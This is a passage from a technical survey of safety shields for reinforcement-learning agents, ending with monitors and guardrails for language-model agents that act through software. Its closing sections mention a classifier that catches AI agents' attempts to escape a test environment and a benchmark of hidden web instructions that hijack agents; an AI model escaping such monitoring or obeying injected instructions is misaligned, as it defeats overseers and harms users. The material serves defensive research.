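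The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. Agents using them earned little at first, then approached the reward of the agent with exact probabilities as the intervals narrowed. Agents using the point-estimate shield often earned a high reward, including in Pac-Man, but frequently missed the required safety level with small and moderate samples.

A point estimate gives an unseen transition a probability of zero. An action with a 5% risk of an accident has a 60% chance of showing none in ten trials. With five such actions, each tried ten times, there is a 99% chance that at least one shows no accident and looks safe. A shield that looks for low estimated risk will favor the actions whose trials happened to include few or no accidents.

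With too few samples, sometimes no robust shield existed. In slippery Pac-Man, even the safest policy had a worst-case risk above the 50% limit. The version that had to infer the graph also needed a minimum number of samples before it could start. A designer with too few samples has to collect more data or accept a higher risk.

The safety measurements are coarse. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, and a policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a failure. The experiments are therefore better evidence that point estimates fail than that robust shields succeed. The proof is stronger support for the success of robust shields.

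### Looking at the data more than once

A designer may want to collect data, compute a shield, and collect more data if the shield is too strict. This can invalidate ordinary confidence intervals, which are reliable when the number of samples is fixed in advance. A designer who stops as soon as the result looks good is more likely to stop at a misleading result.

Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier work on verifying MDPs from samples. They prove that for some transition probabilities, ordinary intervals computed after every new sample are certain to exclude the true value at some point.

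A simple fix is to divide the failure probability τ among the checks. The i-th check could use τ/(i(i + 1)), so that the shares add up to at most τ however many checks there are. But this treats each check as a separate experiment, although later checks reuse the earlier data.

Confidence sequences avoid that waste. They are series of intervals that, with the chosen confidence, all contain the true probability, no matter how many observations are made. One way to construct them is to test every candidate probability q against the data. For each observation, the program divides the probability predicted from the earlier data by the probability under q, then multiplies these ratios together. If q is the true value, the probability that this product ever exceeds 1/τ is at most τ, so the program can discard every q for which it does. Kueffner and colleagues combined confidence sequences with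 a sampling method that updates its results after each step, and needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art.

### Updating the shield while the agent learns

An earlier paper, *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020), re-estimates a shield's model during operation. It attaches shields to traffic-light controllers. The model's state contains the number of cars waiting on each road and the controller's next command. The model's structure is known, since only a few cars can arrive or leave in one time step, but its probabilities depend on the traffic.

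In the example, 162 next states are possible, and each starts with a weight of 1. After every observation, the program multiplies all the weights by a factor λ and adds 1 to the weight of the state that occurred. With λ = 0.9, the first observation gives the observed state a weight of 1.9 and the others 0.9, which raises the observed state's estimated probability from about 0.6% to 1.3%. The program recomputes the shield every 500 seconds.

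The shields cut waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with the unshielded controller when traffic in a simulation shifted to one direction, or when a blocked highway sent cars through side streets in Helsinki. They minimized a combination of queue imbalance and a penalty for interfering, but did not bound the probability of an unsafe state.

The factor λ lets the estimates follow changing traffic, but it also limits how precise they can become. The total weight of past observations never exceeds 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9. That is too little data to show that an event has a probability below 0.001. The intervals in the previous sections avoid this limit by assuming that the probabilities never change.

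Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues apply the idea to safety probabilities in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The transition graph is known, and the agent can only start episodes from the initial state. By default, a program re-estimates the probabilities and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes, with a risk threshold of 5% and a horizon of 100 steps. They compared three estimators:

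- A smoothed point estimate starts with nine imaginary observations of each possible outcome. An action that leads either to safety or to a crash needs 162 uneventful trials before its estimated risk falls to 5%.
- Hoeffding intervals come with a guarantee but need the most data.
- Linearly updating intervals start wide and shrink faster, without a guarantee. Starting from almost 0 to 1, five crashes in 100 trials can narrow the interval to between 4.5% and 13.6%.

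A cautious shield uses the worst case within the intervals, while an optimistic shield uses the best case. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, the cautious shield blocks it and the optimistic one allows it.

The Hoeffding guarantee covers one model at a time. The experiments used a joint failure probability of 10% per estimate, so after ten updates the failure bounds add up to 100% and no longer guarantee that all ten models were correct. Confidence sequences would solve this problem.

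In 5% of its steps, the agent also ignores the shield and picks any action at random, so the shield doesn't fully protect it during training. Brorholt and colleagues deliberately allowed unrestricted random choices because, when they restricted them to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In two of the five environments, it then missed better routes.

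Each configuration ran 100 times. In most environments, training with the adaptive shield, using its default cautious setting and linearly updating intervals, caused about as many violations as training with a shield that had the true probabilities. The benefit over no shield was largest in "crossroads" and "gravity". In crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and 0% with the adaptive shield. In gravity, where checkpoints lie close to a gravity well, it was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and about 4% with the adaptive shield, but the average reward with the adaptive shield was 8.3, compared with 19.9 for the shield with the true probabilities.

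Results were worse on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, where the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The agent had found an imperfect route early and flown it often, so the intervals for that route's transition probabilities were narrow. Less familiar routes had wide intervals, so the cautious shield rated them as less safe, even if they were actually safer, and kept the agent on the familiar route. An optimistic shield leaves room to try the alternatives, and the cautious shield did not always produce the safer policy.

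The agent's behavior also limits what it learns about the environment. The model improved most at the first update. After that, the agent mostly repeated the same paths, so the estimates for those paths improved while the rest of the model hardly changed. With smoothed point estimates, the agent in one grid world almost never left the area around its starting position.

The choice of horizon had a large effect in two environments:

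| Horizon | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

A longer horizon makes the shield stricter because it covers dangers further ahead and gives the adversary more steps in which to exploit wide intervals.

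No update schedule was best in every environment. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 eliminated unsafe episodes in the gravity task but raised their share from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task. In three environments, the agent's reward dropped temporarily while the agent adapted to a new shield.

### Learning about danger without causing it

Estimating how dangerous an action is from data requires trying it. If an action causes a crash once in 1,000 trials on average, 12,900 trials will cause about 13 crashes. Even if the rate is only once in 10,000, there is a 72% chance of at least one crash in those 12,900 trials. A cautious shield would block the trials, because it treats an untested action much like one that has proved dangerous. The agent would then never collect the data that could show the action is safe.

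A known transition graph removes part of this problem, because the shield can allow an action without any trials if none of the action's outcomes can lead to an unsafe state. An agent could start with a worst-case shield computed from the graph and collect data safely inside the winning region. But it would learn least about the actions the shield forbids, which are the ones whose probabilities could change the shield's decision.

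Crashes in a simulator are harmless, and a simulator that can start in any state can also supply data on situations that an agent starting from the initial state would rarely reach. But the intervals then narrow around the simulator's probabilities, which may differ from the real ones. If gusts have a probability of 5% in the simulator and 8% on the street, more simulated flights only make the designer more confident in the wrong number. The distance is 0.03 per step, so the error over 20 steps could be as large as 0.6. The designer can widen the intervals to allow for this gap, but must estimate its size from real flights or knowledge of the physics.

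Transition probabilities can also be estimated from existing records. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from a fixed dataset that an earlier policy produced. They assume that the transition graph and the unsafe states are known, bound the probabilities with Hoeffding intervals, and apply the worst-case recursion. An algorithm then searches for a better policy among the actions the shield allows, and keeps the earlier policy's behavior where data is scarce. On four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved both average and worst-case performance, particularly with little data.

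Estimating the probabilities from an earlier policy's records adds no new risk during learning, but the records contain little about actions that policy avoided. The intervals for those actions therefore stay wide, and the shield will probably block any that the graph shows might lead to an accident.

The designer can also assume that different states share the same unknown quantity, as the adaptive proofs for trains and cars do with physical constants. If a fatal gust has the same probability everywhere, the drone can measure that probability over an open field, where the gust does no harm. This leaves one unknown probability instead of 10,000, and about 3,700 flights without such a gust are enough to put it below 0.001 with 95% confidence, compared with 32 million trials when every state and action needs its own data. But if the wind is stronger between buildings than over the field, the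 estimate is too low, and more flights over the field will not correct it.

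## Learning the predictive model itself

Counting how often a gust pushes the drone off course requires a list of cells to count in. An agent that steers by camera has no such list, and it almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so a separate count for each image would rarely exceed one. The agent has to learn which observations amount to the same situation before it can predict danger.

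Researchers have tried inferring a small automaton from past runs, training a neural network that simulates the environment, and classifying actions as safe or unsafe without simulation. All three approaches still need someone to supply a signal that marks violations.

### Inferring an automaton from past runs

In Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, the shield starts with safety rules but no transitions. While the agent trains, a program repeats the following cycle:

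1. It records each run as a sequence of the agent's actions, the environment's observable moves and the resulting outputs. For the water tank, a move is the amount of water that flowed in and out, and the output is "low", "safe" or "high".
2. It arranges the runs in a tree, in which runs that begin the same way share a branch until they diverge.
3. It merges points in the tree whose recorded continuations agree, which turns the tree into a finite automaton.
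4. It combines the automaton with the safety rules, solves the resulting safety game, and gives the agent a new list of allowed actions.

Merging lets the shield forbid actions the agent has never tried. Suppose two histories both brought the tank to 98 liters. After the first, the agent opened the valve and the tank overflowed. After the second, it has only closed the valve. If the program merges the two points, the shield forbids opening the valve in both cases.

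A wrong merge can make the shield block harmless actions. The standard algorithm, RPNI, merges two points unless the data contradict the merge. Early in training, a history that ends at 50 liters can look the same as one that ends at 98, because the few continuations recorded for both produced the output "safe". If RPNI merged them, the shield would forbid opening the valve on a half-full tank. Waga and colleagues therefore allow a merge only if the two points share a sufficiently long recorded continuation.

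They also count any action without a recorded outcome as safe. A conservative abstraction would count it as unsafe, but here that would block everything the agent hasn't tried, and the model would never grow. The shield can therefore prevent only accidents that resemble earlier ones.

Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is correct once the automaton covers everything the real system can do. If the agent eventually tries every action the shield allows, and episodes are long enough, training leads to a safe shield. The proof does not bound the number of accidents before then. It also assumes that the same action and the same environment move always have the same result, so it would not hold if gusts that no sensor registers changed the result.

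The experiments covered seven tasks, with 30 training runs each. The shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behavior in every task, from 77% fewer in a car-racing game to only 20% fewer (5,623 instead of 6,996) in a grid world with a second robot that moved at random.

The shield made the final controllers safer in one task and less safe in two. The share of safe test episodes rose from 57% to 100% in a taxi task, but fell from 80% to 73% in the grid world and from 93% to 89% in a sidewalk-following task, probably because the shield also blocked useful exploration. In the other four tasks, the final controllers were safe with or without the shield.

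Rebuilding the automaton added as much as two and a half hours to training. Two of the tasks used camera images, but the shield needed a simplified version of each observation, which somebody had to design.

### Simulating futures in a neural world model

A neural network can learn that simplification. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) builds a shield on Dreamer, a learning algorithm that includes a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen next. The network compresses the observations so far into a list of numbers called the latent state. It predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and it can repeat this step many times without generating an image.

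He et al. add an output that predicts whether a latent state is unsafe. They train it on labels that the environment supplies at every step, and call the method latent shielding.

To check an action, the shield simulates a small number of futures, 20 in the grid-world experiments. Each begins with the proposed action and continues with the agent's policy plus a little noise. If the share of futures with a predicted violation exceeds a threshold, such as 15%, the shield tries other actions until one passes. If none passes, it picks an action at random.

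The probabilistic shields described earlier assume that the agent will act as safely as possible after the action under review. Latent shielding instead simulates what the agent would do, so the estimate includes the risk of the agent's later choices. But the shield can block a harmless action because a poorly trained policy would crash a few steps later.

At the start of training, the model's predictions are useless. If it labeled every state unsafe, the shield would interfere constantly, and the agent would collect little data to correct the model with. He et al. therefore introduce the shield gradually. In the grid world, they left it off for ten episodes, then used it in every third episode, then in every second, and in every episode after the thirtieth. Agents trained on this schedule earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents shielded from the beginning.

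The table compares latent shielding to using no shield and to a bounded-prescience shield, which searches ahead in the true simulator. In the driving task, a car must stop close to a cliff edge while its controls sometimes stick. The figures are averages over five agents.

| Task | Phase | No shield | Latent shield | True simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, fixed map | Training, total | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
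| | Test, per episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Grid world, generated maps | Training, total | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| | Test, per episode | 33.7 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | Training, total | 90 | 58 | 24 |
| | Test, per episode | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | Training, total | 158 | 92 | 80 |
| | Test, per episode | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

On the generated maps, latent shielding cut the final agents' test violations by 87% but cut violations during training by only 8%, which is well within the variation between agents. Shielding with the true simulator prevented every violation in both grid worlds, so the violations under the latent shield come from having to learn the model and from checking only a sample of possible futures.

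### Approximate model-based shielding

The latent shield looked only two steps ahead in the grid worlds and six in the driving task. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) extend the horizon to 30 steps and replace the random fallback with a learned backup policy. Inside the world model of DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, they train a task policy to maximize reward and the backup policy to minimize a predicted cost, which is 10 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

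Before each action, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates the proposed action and then 14 more steps of the task policy, and repeats this 512 times.
2. It adds up the predicted costs in each simulated run, discounting later ones slightly. Two further networks, called safety critics, estimate the cost of everything after the last simulated step, and the shield uses the lower estimate.
3. It counts a run as safe if the total is below the discounted cost of a single violation at step 30, which is about 9.2.
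4. It calculates the share of safe runs. If this share is at least 1 − Δ + ε, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

Here Δ is the accepted risk and ε is a margin for estimation errors. The experiments use Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.09, so at least 99% of the runs, or 507 of the 512, must be safe.

The test in step 3 works if every predicted cost is close to either 0 or 10, but a critic estimates an average cost. If a simulated run ends in a state from which half of all futures soon lead to a violation, an accurate critic returns about 5, and the run still counts as safe.

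The shield also doesn't check whether the backup policy can still prevent the accident, which model predictive shielding does before every action. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, because the agent has to learn every component from scratch.

They tested the shield on five Atari games, with one training run of 10 million steps per game. The comparison agents used DreamerV3 either without any protection or with a penalty for violations that adjusts during training:

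| Game | Training violations, unprotected | Training violations, penalty | Training violations, shield | Best score, unprotected | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
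| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

Training with the shield produced the fewest violations of the three in every game, and in three games it also raised the best score considerably. But in Enduro, two standard algorithms with neither a world model nor a shield had even fewer violations (129,012 and 108,000). With a single run per game, some of these differences may be due to chance. The violations were all counted during training, so they don't measure how safe the final agents were.

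In these games, avoiding violations usually helps the score. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) instead uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the fastest route often leads through a hazard. The two policies worked against each other there. The task policy steered towards the hazard, the backup policy braked, and at the next step the task policy steered back towards it.

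To fix this, they also penalize the task policy for predicted violations. With the simplest penalty, the shielded agent averaged 9,354 training violations over five runs in the easiest task, compared with 24,996 for a DreamerV3 agent with an adaptive penalty and no shield. In the other two tasks, the averages were 29,720 against 52,157 and 11,423 against 28,639. The shielded agents learned more slowly and ended with lower rewards, for example 10.6 against 15.8 in the second task. In a run ten times as long, the agent with the simplest penalty became unstable, while two more elaborate penalties kept learning stable.

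### Sampling error and model error

The share of safe runs is an estimate based on a limited number of simulations. The Hoeffding margin used earlier for transition counts also gives the number of runs m needed for an error of at most ε with failure probability δ:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound requires about 1,060 simulated runs, and halving ε quadruples that number. The number doesn't depend on the size of the environment or the length of the runs, which makes the method attractive for tasks with images. The 99% confidence applies to each estimate separately, so over 10 million actions the bound allows up to 100,000 estimates to be off by more than 0.05.

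The formula covers only the error from simulating too few futures, not errors in the world model itself. A model trained only on data from dry roads may wrongly predict that the car will stop in time on ice, even if it simulates a million futures.

A second theorem in Goodall and Belardinelli's 2023 paper covers learned models. It requires four times as many runs, about 4,240 in the example, and assumes that the model's error is at most ε/n per step in every state, where n is the horizon. The error is the total variation distance used earlier for estimated probabilities. For 30 steps and ε = 0.05, the limit is 1/600 per step.

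That limit is twice as large as it should be. If the model omits a fatal event with this probability, as the drone's model omits the gust, the omission could account for 4.9 of the 5 percentage points over 30 steps, leaving hardly anything for sampling error. A per-step limit of ε/(2n) avoids the problem. The 2024 paper measures model error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, and its condition implies exactly this stricter limit.

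Either condition is hard to meet. The 2023 paper derives a sufficient number of trials for environments with few enough states to count. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next cells, reaching an error of 1 in 600 with 99% confidence would take about 46 million trials of each action in each cell. The formula is crude, so fewer trials may be enough. There is no comparable bound for a neural world model trained on images.

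Training reduces the model's prediction error on the data the agent has collected, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy in states the agent hasn't visited. Goodall and Belardinelli call their assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may only have to hold in the part of the environment that matters for safety. That part includes the states just before an accident, where a well-shielded agent collects little data.

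### Bounding the model error for smooth dynamics

Physical systems often change smoothly, so a measurement in one state also limits what can happen nearby. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, use this to include the model error in the shield's calculation. Their method has four steps:

1. It fits a model to recorded transitions with deep kernel learning, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
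2. It divides the continuous state space into cells. For every cell and action, it computes where the system could go next, allowing for prediction error, noise and the size of the cell.
3. It turns the results into an interval for the probability of each transition between cells, which gives a robust MDP like the ones built from counts.
4. It removes every action whose worst-case risk reaches the threshold, recalculates the risks and repeats this until nothing changes.

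If no action in a cell meets the threshold, the algorithm keeps the least risky one and reports that the cell isn't guaranteed safe.

The guarantee holds for the real system only if the noise is bounded and the dynamics are smooth to a known degree. The designer has to supply a number that limits how complicated the dynamics can be. Data alone can't confirm this number, because a function can look smooth at every measured point and still jump between two of them.

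For a system with two variables, 1,000 recorded transitions per action were enough. Building the model took about 16 minutes, and computing the shield took less than a second. With a risk threshold of 5%, 1,000-step simulations from a million random starting points had no violations.

The second test involved a satellite that had to keep its battery above 20% and its reaction wheels, which control its orientation, below a speed limit. The model had six variables and 51,450 cells. Building it took 17 hours and 125,000 simulated transitions for each mode of operation. The shield guaranteed safety for the next two one-minute steps in 59.6% of the cells, and found no action that could guarantee safety in 20.4%.

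Reed and Lahijanian then simulated 1,000 satellites that chose actions at random for ten orbits. All the shielded satellites stayed safe, and all the unshielded ones failed, usually because they ran out of power. These results are for deployment, after data had been collected in a simulator.

However, when the requirement was to remain safe forever, the algorithm could not certify any action. Reed and Lahijanian suspect that the six variables leave out too much. For instance, they include how fast the wheels spin but not in which direction. Adding variables would help, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

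### Classifying actions without simulating futures

A shield can also try to recognize dangerous actions directly. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, do this with a method called ADVICE:

1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes without a shield while a program records every pair of state and action.
2. The program labels a pair unsafe if the episode ended in failure immediately afterwards. It labels a pair safe if the action completed all or part of the task, or was the first in its episode. It leaves the remaining pairs unlabeled and doesn't use them.
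3. A neural network, the contrastive autoencoder, learns to convert each labeled pair into a point, so that pairs with the same label lie close together and pairs with different labels lie far apart.
4. When the agent proposes an action, the shield converts the new pair into a point and finds its five nearest neighbors. With the default setting, the action goes ahead if at least four of them are safe.
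5. Otherwise, the shield tests a range of alternatives and picks the one with the highest expected reward among those that pass. If none passes, the original action goes ahead.

The labels mark where an accident happens, not the dangerous states that lead to it. If the car in the cliff example misses its last chance to brake, it goes over the edge two seconds later. With ten decisions per second, the program labels the last of about 20 decisions unsafe and discards the rest. The network may place the earlier ones near the last because the situations are similar, but the training doesn't require it to.

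Bethell and colleagues prove that the probability of misclassifying a pair is at most e^(−γ²/(2σ²)), where γ is the distance between the safe and unsafe groups and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If γ is three times σ, the bound is about 1%. The proof assumes that new pairs fall into the same groups with normally distributed noise, so the bound doesn't cover kinds of danger that were missing from the first 1,000 episodes.

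The number of safe neighbors required can vary between three and five. After each episode, the program compares the share of recent episodes (usually the last three) that ended in a violation with p, the share over the last 25. It makes the shield stricter if the recent share exceeds p + √(p(1 − p)) and more lenient if it is below p − √(p(1 − p)).

Bethell and colleagues intend the second rule to give a safely behaving agent more freedom, but it can relax the shield only after more than half of the last 25 episodes have ended in a violation. This is because p − √(p(1 − p)) is positive only if p is above one half, and a share can't be negative. With p = 20%, the limits are 60% and −20%, so two violations in three episodes make the shield stricter, but even a run of episodes without violations doesn't make it more lenient.

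In experiments with a simulated car that detects obstacles by lidar, Bethell and colleagues report about 50% fewer violations during training than competing methods. The agent earned somewhat less reward because it took longer routes around obstacles, but the difference almost disappeared when episodes were twice as long. A simpler shield that stores fatal state-action pairs never intervened, because the car's roughly 32 sensor readings never repeated closely enough.

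The main plots reset every method's violation count to zero at episode 1,000, so the 50% figure excludes the earlier accidents that ADVICE learned from.

### Learning from violations

All these methods depend on a test for violations that somebody else wrote. In the Atari experiments, the safety labels came from Giacobbe and Kroening's earlier study. ADVICE doesn't need separate labels, but only because the simulator ends the episode when the car hits something. On a real car, an engineer would have to install a contact sensor and decide which contacts count.

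Most of the methods also need examples of violations. He et al. call visits to unsafe states during training a "necessary sacrifice" unless the model can be trained in advance. They found that the world model of the agent shielded by the true simulator made poorer predictions than those of the other agents. They suggest that it had trouble representing unsafe states because the agent had never entered one. A learned shield has the same problem, because the better it works, the fewer new violations its model has to learn from.

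The violations made while learning the model can happen somewhere less harmful. Bethell and colleagues trained ADVICE on maps with randomly placed obstacles, then used it on a map where the obstacles formed a wall. It cut violations there by more than half over 1,000 episodes, without a new unshielded phase. Both maps had the same car, sensors and type of obstacle, so the result gives little evidence about moving from a simulator to a real road.

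Goodall and Belardinelli suggest starting from existing records or expert demonstrations, which would give the model some data before the agent acts. But skilled drivers rarely crash, so their records contain few examples of the crashes the shield has to recognize. Wendl and colleagues' method doesn't need crashes, but only because the designer supplies a backup policy that is already safe.

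## Shields for language-model agents that act through software

A language-model agent uses a language model, like those behind chatbots, to choose actions. The model reads a request, proposes a command, a click or a call to another program (a "tool"), reads the result, and proposes the next step. Ordinary software executes each proposal, so a post-shield can check each proposal first.

The other things a shield needs are harder to provide. The delivery drone had four moves, while a command line accepts any text. There are about 4 × 10^39 possible commands of exactly 20 characters, so no pre-shield can list the allowed ones. Nobody can list the states either, since they include every file on the computer and every website it can reach. The effect of an action may also depend on facts outside the program. The same command to delete a folder is harmless if a backup exists in another building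 and disastrous if none does.

Some shields for these agents only check the proposed action against rules. Others try to predict what the action will lead to.

### Rules about the proposed action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the task, run a preset action or make the language model reconsider. No prediction is necessary, because the designer has already decided which transfers need confirmation. But someone has to supply the test for family members, and it must distinguish the user's son Bob from a new colleague called Bob.

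Wang and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that writes and runs programs. They gave it 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories, and wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 they did not flag, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent had not written the bug the instruction asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. Most of the other unflagged programs were in one category, code that can leak secrets through side effects such as its running time, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs.

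The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and judged 17% of them harmless. These included all 24 programs in a category about unpacking stored data, which can be dangerous if an attacker wrote the data. The rule detected the risky operation, but the data was harmless. Since every instruction in the test was meant to be risky, the share of false alarms in everyday programming could be quite different.

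For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule lets the robot pour water only onto objects on a list, such as houseplants. If the designer leaves out an object that needs water, the robot won't water it, but this mistake is less harmful than pouring water on a laptop.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the household robot, 95.6% of the plans these rules flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. The model's rules also caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Newer models may write better rules, but a user who sees few false alarms could easily overestimate how many hazards such rules catch.

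*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from organizations' existing written policies and translate them into temporal logic, the notation used for the water tank. It groups the rules by action, so a proposal to delete data triggers only the rules about deletion. It then uses tools to check the relevant facts.

Some extracted rules are inaccurate, so the program learns a weight for each one from real or simulated runs. It adds up the weights of the rules that would be satisfied if the agent acted, does the same for not acting, and converts the two sums into probabilities proportional to e^sum. The shield allows the action if its probability minus the probability of not acting is at least ε. Suppose ε = −0.1, the agent tries to delete data without consent, and the only relevant rule forbids this. If the rule has a weight of 2, the probabilities are 0.12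 for deleting and 0.88 for not deleting, so the shield blocks the deletion. If the weight is 0.1, the difference is only −0.05, so the shield allows it. A low weight can therefore let the agent do something that the policy document forbids without exception.

On a benchmark covering six web environments, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the violated rules and had a false-positive rate of 4.8%. The unsafe runs in this benchmark came from attacks on the agents, so unsafe runs should be rarer in normal use. If one run in a hundred were unsafe and the same rates applied to whole runs, about five out of six alarms would be false.

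A language model can also judge the action without explicit rules. In *OSGuard* (2026), a model receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a narrower check that the company uses in its own tests. A classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any flagged action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

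### Learning how an agent usually behaves

A rule about single actions can miss a danger that builds up over time. Suppose a household agent turns on the stove and then goes to fetch a package. Each action is fine on its own, but the agent must not be away from the stove for more than ten minutes. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to motivate a monitor that predicts violations based on earlier runs.

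The designer specifies a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and which combinations are unsafe or impossible. The program then counts how often each combination follows another. In the stove example, when the stove was off and the agent was in the kitchen, the stove was on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, or 17%. From these frequencies, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold θ.

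The result is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without a choice of actions. It describes what this agent tends to do, so a designer who switches to another language model has to collect new runs. The designer also can't use the chain to compare the proposed action with an alternative.

The researchers used 30 runs to learn each model. In seven simulated driving scenarios, with conventional driving software instead of a language model, the monitor warned before every violation. With θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the check takes. Raising θ to 0.7 extended that warning to 15 seconds, but every safe drive triggered a false alarm. At θ = 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%.

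The household tests, which did use a language model, show a similar tradeoff:

| Response | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent if θ = 0.3 is not met | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent if θ = 0.5 is not met | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent if θ = 0.7 is not met | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent if θ = 0.9 is not met | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent if θ = 0.9 is not met | 14.1% | 47.7% |

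A warning preserved most of the agent's usefulness, but the agent could still ignore it. ProbGuard also has a statistical guarantee, but it would require between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household models. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they used only 30, and that the guarantee would not cover errors from a poorly chosen set of facts. They did not test the monitor on agents that operate a computer.

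### Predicting the effects of a click

A short list of facts is enough to describe a stove but not an office computer, so *SafePred* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) uses a language model as the world model. The learned shields for games needed examples of violations from the agent's own experience, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about software, websites and what can go wrong with them.

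The main example is an agent that has to get a Python program running. It upgrades the computer's own copy of Python, which fixes the immediate problem but breaks other software that depends on the old version. A check of the current screen would probably approve the upgrade.

SafePred works as follows:

1. A language model turns safety documents into a list of policies.
2. For each proposed action, the world model receives the current screen, the task, the plan, the recent steps and the policies.
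3. It describes in words what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example whether it creates an obstacle that can't be undone.
4. It lists the policies that the predicted outcome violates, and a fixed formula converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is within a threshold, the action may go ahead. If no proposed action passes, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again.

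The policies serve as the safety predicate and the language model as the safety model. There is no guarantee of safety, because there is neither a list of transitions nor a bound on the prediction error.

Chen, Liao and colleagues report safety rates above 97.6% on two benchmarks. On one, WASP, agents also completed up to 21.4% more of their work than with checks that don't predict consequences. But WASP tests whether instructions hidden in web content can hijack an agent, which the researchers classify as a short-term risk, so the WASP results are weak evidence that the method foresees delayed damage like the Python upgrade. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to phone apps and also screens the user's instruction before the agent starts.

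### Are the predictions responsible for the safety gains?

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on office-style digital workflows and simulated household tasks. The agent had no predictions in one setting, could ask for one in another, and in a third could run an eligible action only after a prediction had cleared it.

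The table compares results without predictions to results with mandatory checks. The first two scores, out of 100, measure how well the agent kept to its permissions and how much of the workflow it completed. The household figure is the percentage of tasks confirmed as both successful and safe.

| Model | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Safe household success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
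| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

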